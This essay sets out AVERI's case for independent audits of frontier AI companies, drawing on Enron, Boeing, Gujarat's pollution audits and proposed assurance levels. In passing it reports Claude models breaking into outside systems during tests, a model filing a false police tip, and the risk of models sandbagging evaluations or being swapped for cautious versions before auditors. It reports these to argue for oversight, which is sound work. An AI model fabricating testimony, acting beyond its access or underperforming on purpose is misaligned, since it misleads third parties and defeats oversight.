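# AVERI's case for independent audits as the basis of trust in frontier AI companies

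## Why AVERI thinks company self-reporting is not enough

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US nonprofit think tank that wants independent auditors to check what the leading AI companies claim about the safety and security of their systems. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026. OpenAI and rivals such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind already test their models for dangerous abilities and publish reports on the results, sometimes with the help of outside testers. But at the time of AVERI's launch, nobody was forcing the companies to run these tests or to report them to any common standard, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). A few state laws now require some reporting,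 but outsiders still have to trust what the companies report.

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute aims to make third-party audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". The two goals conflict because a rush of demand tends to produce shallow audits, and Brundage worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and turn a profit. AVERI researches standards, builds tools and works with companies on pilot projects meant to show that such audits can work. It does not plan to become an audit firm, and Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the routine audits.

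At launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, several individuals, and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor supplies a majority of the money. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI and writes standards that auditors would check, so it would benefit if audits became more common. Five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties don't make AVERI's argument for independent audits wrong, but they are the kind it wants auditors to disclose.

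Brundage was working at OpenAI in 2020 when he and a large group of coauthors proposed third-party auditing in the report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, linking it to the danger of an AI arms race. He later led OpenAI's policy research and then advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for more capable AI. He left in October 2024, explaining in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased. He acknowledged that people are right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money involved. In the same post, he made an argument that anticipated AVERI: companies cut corners on safety partly because each assumes the others will, and none can see what the others do. He wanted to find out how a company could credibly prove its safety without giving away its secrets.

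### The terms and the strategy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the founding paper published with AVERI's launch, supplies most of the vocabulary. It uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models and systems no more than about a year behind the best. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. *Evaluation* means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. In a *frontier AI audit*, outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

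A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

Audits are one part of a larger system that Brundage described in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* in June 2025. Standards define what counts as safe and secure enough, evidence shows whether a company meets them, and incentives (fines, insurance prices, the demands of large customers) give the company a reason to do so.

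Standards, audits and enforcement are only useful together. Without a standard, an auditor can report that a company kept its promises, but those promises may have been weak. If there are standards and penalties but no reliable evidence, every company will claim to comply, and a careful company can't show that it is more careful than the others. Rivals then suspect each other and cut corners to keep up, which Brundage thought was already happening in 2025. If nobody acts on the findings, a damning audit has no consequences for the company, and firms that volunteer for audits pay for something their competitors avoid.

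It also matters whether standards are agreed before auditors start work. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that AI labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards. On that timetable, the auditors would start before the standards they need are agreed.

### What goes wrong when companies report on themselves

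The people who judge whether a model is safe to release work for a company that loses ground to its rivals if it delays. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a model can launch on time. Outside testers do not remove the problem as long as the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. A motive to shade results isn't proof that anyone has done so, but the argument requires only that outsiders cannot tell an honest report from a shaded one.

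Honest people can also fool themselves. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. As evidence that outsiders help, they point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. This shows the value of outside review, but those testers were public bodies, and AVERI wants private auditors to do most audits under public oversight.

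A better example came later in 2026. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, but the search missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff found the missing set in August while assembling files to share with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth break-in from seven months earlier, which Anthropic's own staff discovered because METR was going to look. Homewood and colleagues report a similar effect in ordinary workplaces, where research shows that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

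Companies also make claims that nobody could check, which Brundage calls "too-vague-to-be-verified". If a company promises to keep risk at an acceptable level and never defines the level, no event could show that it broke the promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the main developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index describes their safety frameworks as having "weak teeth" and notes that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. But vagueness is a stronger argument for standards than for audits, because an auditor can hardly check a vague promise better than a newspaper reader can, unless the auditor has the power to insist on a definition.

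### Why publishing more would not close the gap

Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more, but companies have good reason to keep some facts private. If a company publishes its model's score on a public safety test, others can often rerun the test. A full account of how a model's safeguards work, however, would help people get around them. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons, and few people would want them to stop. Customer data and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) also have to stay private.

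Brundage and colleagues expect more of the relevant facts to become private. Companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders can't test them. Systems that combine several models will be harder to understand from their final answers, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

Even if a company disclosed everything, most readers would lack the expertise to judge its test results. They would need to understand the conditions of each test, whether it measures the danger it is supposed to measure, and whether the company ran other tests that came out worse. If the company hasn't disclosed everything, finding out about those other tests also requires access to the company, because readers can't tell from its publications what it left out.

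An auditor is meant to solve this by seeing the secret material and publishing only a conclusion. In one AVERI project, Sean McGregor built BenchRisk, a method for grading the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and tell the public how good they are without revealing any questions.

The argument about secrecy seems right, and it is the strongest part of AVERI's case. Conflicts of interest and vague promises have other possible remedies, such as legal penalties and better-written rules, but secrecy leaves few options besides trusted insiders, government inspectors or auditors. The drawback of audits is that the public then has to trust the auditor, who may also be wrong or too friendly with the client. Brundage also counts whistleblower protection as a separate source of evidence, because if employees can safely speak up, their silence is some evidence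 that nothing is wrong.

### Does it matter how dangerous AI is?

People disagree about whether AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, or something far more dangerous. Brundage argues in the launch post that audits make sense either way. Electricity and the internet led to whole industries that test products and secure payments, and nobody had to be a "doomer" to want them. If AI is more dangerous than those technologies, he considers it "totally insane" to give it less outside scrutiny than ordinary technologies get.

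The argument establishes that some outside checking is reasonable on both views, but not that both call for the same kind. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology might be content with tests of particular products in the hospitals and banks that use them, plus ordinary liability when things go wrong. AVERI wants auditors to examine a developer's training processes, internal decisions and security, which goes well beyond certifying that a household appliance is safe. Brundage and colleagues partly concede this when they write that what an audit must do depends on the motive for it, and they offer several grades of audit for that reason.

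A second difficulty is that, by Brundage's own account, outside scrutiny of a technology usually either increases sharply after an accident that kills many people or increases slowly over decades. Someone who considers AI a normal technology could answer that it should follow the same pattern. To argue that AI can't wait, one has to add that it is moving unusually fast or that its first disaster could be unusually bad, and then the argument is no longer neutral between the two camps.

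The observation also rests on shaky numbers. Brundage asked several AI systems to invent ways of scoring how much third-party scrutiny different technologies receive, and to estimate how the scores changed over time and how many people the worst incidents had killed. He concluded that AI gets far less scrutiny than technologies that could kill far fewer people at once, and he thought the result held up across different scoring methods. He also told readers not to take the details too seriously, which is good advice. AI systems trained on much the same text may agree with each other without being right, and the two camps dispute how many people AI could kill in one incident. On his published chart, a technology can also get the top score only if governments approve it before release. Brundage thinks that policy would rarely if ever suit AI, so AI's score is low partly because it lacks a policy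 he doesn't want.

### Two lighter alternatives

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, supports outside assessments within limits. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) treats them as useful "where appropriate" and says they "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. Outsiders can confirm a company's results, test the same claims by other methods, or lend expertise the company lacks. But the Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do the work well and securely, and that repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a few targeted checks may be enough.

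Brundage and colleagues agree with much of this, and also write that auditing complements internal practices and doesn't replace them. AVERI and the Forum disagree about who should decide how assessments are run. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to be informative, while AVERI wants auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen their scope when something looks wrong. A developer with nothing to hide might make the same choices as an independent auditor, but the Forum's approach gives outsiders no way to know that it did.

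Homewood and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, propose a narrower *compliance review*, in which an outsider checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A separate *adequacy review* would judge whether the framework is any good. In the lightest version of the compliance review, one of the Big Four accounting firms would compare public documents and organisation charts with the framework as written, without delaying any decisions, and leave the company to announce that a review had taken place. The fullest version would add technical evidence and staff interviews, happen every year, give the public a summary, and delay some decisions until the company complied in key areas.

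A company can hardly object to a compliance review that holds it to its own words, and a lighter review exposes fewer secrets. Companies have real reason to worry about exposure. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that third parties caused. But a company with an undemanding framework would pass a compliance review easily, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from the lightest version. Worse, such reviews could reward vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. Brundage is also a coauthor of the GovAI paper, which suggests that he sees compliance reviews as a step towards fuller audits.

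### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, make up and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

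Little came of the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of this and other unintended actions, including cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers through a basic software flaw. It describes the real-world impact as "minimal" and doesn't name the affected organisations, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip (81 days from the day it was sent) "unacceptable".

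This case partly supports the defenders of self-reporting. Anthropic found the problem, told the police and published an embarrassing account of it, when the only outside trace was an entry in a spam folder. An auditor who visited once a year would probably have missed it, as would the lighter schemes. Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, so a compliance review would have had little reason to look at stray web forms. The Forum's approach directs outside attention to models near dangerous thresholds, and this was a small model in a routine test. Even Brundage and colleagues set aside incidents that did no very significant harm when they checked their list of risks against 300 recorded AI incidents.

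The episode does support AVERI's insistence on auditing the organisation as well as the model. Before July, an auditor could have asked whether anyone was watching what test models did on live websites, and how soon staff had to tell an outsider whom a test had affected. The police complaint covers both failings. Better monitoring would have brought the tip to light sooner, and a fixed deadline would have got the news to Philadelphia sooner once Anthropic had it. But a deadline is a standard, and somebody has to write it before an auditor can check whether the company meets it. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and as things stand it will make that judgement itself.

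## What AVERI takes from financial auditing, aviation and product testing

AVERI wants AI auditors to work as financial auditors already do, by reading a company's private records and publishing only an opinion. Financial auditors give an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair. Brundage and colleagues trace the modern profession to the 19th century, when foreign investors put large sums into building American railways.

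AVERI treats financial auditing as the richest source of lessons for AI and compares the two part by part. A company's managers write its financial statements, and the auditor checks them. The AI counterpart of a financial statement is the *system card*, a report in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Companies also have *internal controls*, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. The AI equivalents are safety and security measures and records of how a developer used its computing power. Auditors examine controls as well as statements, because a company with poor controls may get its figures right only by luck.

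AVERI also wants to borrow professional practices from financial auditing. Auditors distinguish error from fraud, which takes more probing methods to detect, and they put their duty to the public above their duty to the client.

### How financial audits have failed

Despite that duty, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if Enron disliked the audit. Andersen was also auditing work that its own consultants had helped design, and its internal incentives favoured keeping clients satisfied. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson about dependence on large clients from Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

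Before the Enron scandal, American accountants largely regulated themselves. According to the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*, Congress responded to huge frauds at Enron and WorldCom with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work.

The PCAOB's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes in ways that could miss a problem affecting the whole company. But in Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB Board Member Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Audit Regulator*, the former member, Ho, says the PCAOB encourages this by making auditors prove they followed prescribed procedures rather than show that they found material problems. The board inspected 930 audits in 2024, so if Ho is right, it is encouraging box-ticking on a large scale.

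Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of serious misstatements, but many people also think a clean audit rules out fraud. Brundage and colleagues call this difference the "expectations gap" and concede that audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They conclude that AI auditors must either state that their audit doesn't cover some kinds of deception or get unusually deep access. The gap could be wider in AI, because if an auditor confirms that a system card describes the developer's tests accurately, many readers will take that to mean the model is safe.

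### Aircraft, milk, appliances and hired hackers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much of its work that, according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. AVERI draws the lesson that a company's own staff can't be its independent inspectors, even when they represent the regulator. Brundage and colleagues also use the case to support private auditors, since governments struggle to pay enough to keep experts. That inference is weaker, because the FAA went wrong by handing public work to a private company, and hiring more public inspectors would have been an equally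 natural remedy.

In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, and thousands of babies were hospitalized. Many Chinese consumers distrusted all domestic milk for at least a decade afterwards. Careful AI developers therefore have a selfish reason to want someone to check their careless competitors.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-testing organisation, shows that a market for safety checks can grow even when the law does not require every manufacturer to buy them. Its mark goes on 22 billion products a year, because companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it. Brundage and colleagues add that regulation has often been needed to bring in the remaining companies. Manufacturers pay UL for the mark, which complicates the case against letting companies pay for their own checks. It probably helps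 that a toaster test has a fixed pass mark and that a laboratory with many clients does not depend on any one of them, advantages that frontier AI auditors lack.

In *penetration testing*, a company hires experts to break into its computer systems under agreed rules. They can find weaknesses that a checklist would miss, for instance by combining several small flaws into one serious attack. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to attack safeguards in a similar way. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence is strong, because a hostile government may have more skill and patience than the testers.

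### Keeping the auditor independent

AVERI's first rule is that an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. Even then, an auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, audit firms to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, and everyone to disclose financial ties. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less.

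*Cooling-off periods* would make people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers or hold their shares. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow tasks. This is sensible, but it relaxes the rule where expertise is scarcest.

The more radical remedy is to replace the *auditee-pays model*, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Funding could instead come from insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed pooled fund, open to assessors with a proven record of attacking models and good security of their own. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between the options,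 because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026.

So far the industry is doing the opposite. Under the agreement that Stan reported, AI labs will hire their own safety auditors by 31 December, the last day of AVERI's deadline. The agreement grew out of a White House accord of 29 September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for calling for independent assessments without defining independence, saying who qualifies, or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a developer's safeguards and then assess them, much as Andersen did at Enron. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

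### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards much like the ones AVERI proposes. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could inspect the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

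Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised trial. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, left about half under the old system, and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
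- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the two readings for each pollutant, divided it by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings (a measure of how widely they varied), and averaged the results. A score of 0 meant the auditor agreed with the engineers on average.

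The old system was largely corrupt. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit and that 73% fell in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of factories over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a factory meeting the limit.

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of factories just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

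This is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It also suggests that certificates and rotation rules are not enough, because Gujarat had both. There is similar evidence from credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

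The trial supports the whole package of changes, though, not just changing who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a factory could undermine a higher fee with a side payment. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, auditors would still skip the measurements.

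Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs from Gujarat's factories in important ways. Two AI auditors may use different tests and disagree about what the results mean, whereas two competent engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. Random assignment worked because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all qualified to do much the same job. The few specialist AI evaluators are harder to swap, since Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters often enough to be taken seriously, having cut off the water or electricity of roughly a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial.

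The biggest difference from AI is that Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and chose not to report it honestly. Even an honest AI auditor can fail to know how dangerous a model is, and changing how auditors are paid won't fix that.

### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

Financial auditors can judge a company's accounts because extensive rules specify what accounts must contain. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria with enough detail. Developers mostly decide what goes into a system card, so an auditor could confirm every sentence in one and still have no agreed basis for objecting to what was missing. The lack of shared criteria also weakens the independence rules, because a company could find an honest auditor whose standards happen to suit it. AVERI proposes measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion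 from the same evidence, which would at least show how large this problem is.

Accounting also has a workable idea of *materiality*, the point at which an error or omission is large enough to matter to investors. Auditors can usually express it as a sum of money. AI risk has no common unit, and a small change to a model's instructions could matter more than weeks of extra training. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

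This gap would be manageable if frontier models changed once a year. Annual accounts cover a period that is over, but developers keep changing the models that system cards describe, sometimes within weeks. Outside evaluators already complain that developers update models in the middle of a test, which can invalidate the results. AVERI proposes matching the checks to the pace of change, with a thorough review of management and security once or twice a year, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour. Certificates would lapse when the conditions behind them no longer held. This is a good design, but it needs the missing threshold to determine which updates cancel a certificate. If every update does, developers will rarely have a valid certificate, and if almost none do, certificates will soon be out of date.

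The shortage of clients is just as much of a problem. Accounting codes often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equal fees would need at least seven clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. Twelve companies had safety frameworks in May 2025, enough to support only one such auditor under the stricter limit, but AVERI wants many.

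Brundage and colleagues suggest either a higher limit or auditors with plenty of other business. The large accounting firms would pass easily, but Andersen would have too. The $52 million it earned from Enron would have exceeded a 15% limit only if its total fees were below about $350 million. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with revenue in the billions. A firm-wide limit also does little about a partner whose career depends on one client. The ban on selling consulting to audit clients looks more useful, because it removes much of the income a firm stands to lose.

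One lawsuit could ruin a small specialist auditor. Brundage and colleagues fear that this will drive auditors away from the riskiest systems, so they propose limited legal protection for those who follow best practice. The protection has to be narrow because the threat of liability also helps keep auditors careful.

### Who would oversee the auditors

AVERI proposes a "PCAOB-for-AI", a non-profit "auditor of auditors", to address several of these problems. It would write standards that take effect once the government approves them, accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise measurements. As a non-profit outside the civil service, it could pay enough to compete for experts.

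Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's whole board was replaced on 30 January and that its inspection budget fell by nearly 10%. In May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026), dozens of public comments urged the new leadership to deal with threats to audit quality, including the growing role of private equity in accounting firms. An AI version of the PCAOB would attract at least as much political interest.

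Brundage and colleagues foresaw the danger that the body overseeing auditors could be captured. They would let several governments appoint and remove its board members, fund it from diverse sources, and reserve a significant share of board seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Involving several governments would make the body harder for any one of them to control, but it's difficult to imagine the US government letting foreign governments remove the people who oversee auditors of American AI companies.

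A rival design has more political momentum. Lawfare traces how Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came to back a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. By July 2026 the White House was reviewing a similar plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Google's version. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and participation would be voluntary at first. A FINRA-style body would oversee AI companies directly, rather than overseeing their auditors as the PCAOB does. That would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the industry would fund its own overseer. Tests shortly before release would also miss much of what AVERI wants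 to examine, such as security and internal decisions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, deals more directly with the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse, supported by fees from developers that opt in, that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them to audits. They want Congress to set it up partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which might otherwise have done the testing.

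Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, the clearinghouse is the better answer to the conflict of interest because it would stop the developer from choosing its auditor. AVERI's oversight body could punish a lenient auditor afterwards, but the developer would still make that choice unless the payment model also changed. AVERI's plan is more explicit about checking finished audits, which the Gujarat researchers considered essential, and the two proposals would work better together.

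The clearinghouse's weak point is that participation would be voluntary. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory or cut off its utilities if it failed to submit one. About 30% of the factories in the trial still filed no report in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. An AI developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse without giving a reason, unless its customers or the law penalized it for doing so.

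## How much an audit can establish

An honest auditor with good access can still mislead people by examining too little. Readers may draw a wrong conclusion about a whole company from a correct finding about one part of it, such as one of its many models. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. To avoid it, they want lead auditors to examine a developer's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

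### Why AVERI audits the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a narrower audit can mislead. One is by examining only the best-behaved system. Developers also keep research versions, custom versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, covers Model 2, but an auditor who tested only what customers can use would have missed it.

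A model's settings can also differ from the ones an auditor assumed. The same model becomes more or less dangerous when staff change its instructions, connect a new tool or loosen a *classifier*, a filter that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An audit that relied on the documented settings would have been wrong for most of a year, however carefully the auditor had tested the model.

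Practices that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Testers routinely switch off a model's cyber safeguards to measure what it can do, which is reasonable in a sealed simulation. Internet access is also ordinary for a model whose safeguards are on. In the four Claude break-ins, Claude had internet access while its safeguards were off. Anthropic traced all four to tests from one outside partner, in which Claude's instructions described a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An audit of the model alone would probably have missed the danger.

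The remaining error is to judge a company's security by its product. A developer might protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's filters. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and think there are probably many more cases.

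Auditing a whole company is harder, and nobody has a settled method for combining test scores, security findings and staff interviews into one judgement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was an early attempt at part of such an audit. Over one month, METR assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It looked at only one type of risk, *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

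### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor still takes on trust. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their projected dates for reaching the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor can see | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
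| AAL-1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks, up to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | $1 million or more | Some inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
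| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer says it has disclosed every training run above a certain size. The claim matters because a hidden run could produce a dangerous model that nobody outside the company knows about.

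At AAL-1, the auditor would rely almost entirely on the company's word, so an honest auditor could report only that the company denied any such run and that nothing in the documents contradicted the denial. Auditors at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They can't find abilities that take skill to draw out, or anything the company hides. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits of this kind. For that review, METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

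At AAL-2, the auditor could compare samples of training logs with records of computing use and question the engineers. It could then conclude only that the sampled records agreed with the company's account. It would still be assuming that the samples were typical and that nobody had kept a training run out of the records. AAL-2 is better suited to finding sloppiness, such as a release checklist that staff skip or a favourable test result picked from a larger set. Auditors also rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get.

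AAL-2 seems to be arriving piecemeal and a few months late. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This goes well beyond AAL-1 access. But AAL-2 also calls for months of work, accredited auditors and cooling-off periods, and this is one arrangement at one company.

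An AAL-3 auditor could state that continuous monitoring had accounted for the company's computing use and revealed no hidden run above the limit. An audit at this level should expose most concealment and corner-cutting. The auditor would still be relying on the monitoring equipment and the chips, which a very sophisticated cheat might have tampered with. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pays for the audit and that an oversight body can inspect it. AVERI's date of early 2027 looks too hopeful, because it is only weeks away and both requirements are still proposals.

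At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out even fairly small hidden runs by a company determined to cheat. The only remaining doubts would be about evasion methods nobody had thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision this level partly for agreements between rival states, and in January 2026 they considered it infeasible. Some of the technology exists on a small scale. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a system that uses protected areas of NVIDIA chips to keep each side's secrets from the other during a test, but only on small models outside commercial use.

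### Catching deceit as well as error

The biggest jump is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because at AAL-3 auditors stop assuming the company is honest. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem" in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted, so testers measured the exhaust correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. An AI developer could likewise show auditors a more cautious model than the one it sells or uses internally.

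Random sampling is reasonably good at catching careless violations. If 1% of a company's release decisions broke its own rules and an auditor checked 100 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation would be about 63% (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If the company can control which records the auditor sees, that chance can fall to zero, however large the sample. Financial auditors have had far more practice than AI auditors and still have a weak record of catching fraud.

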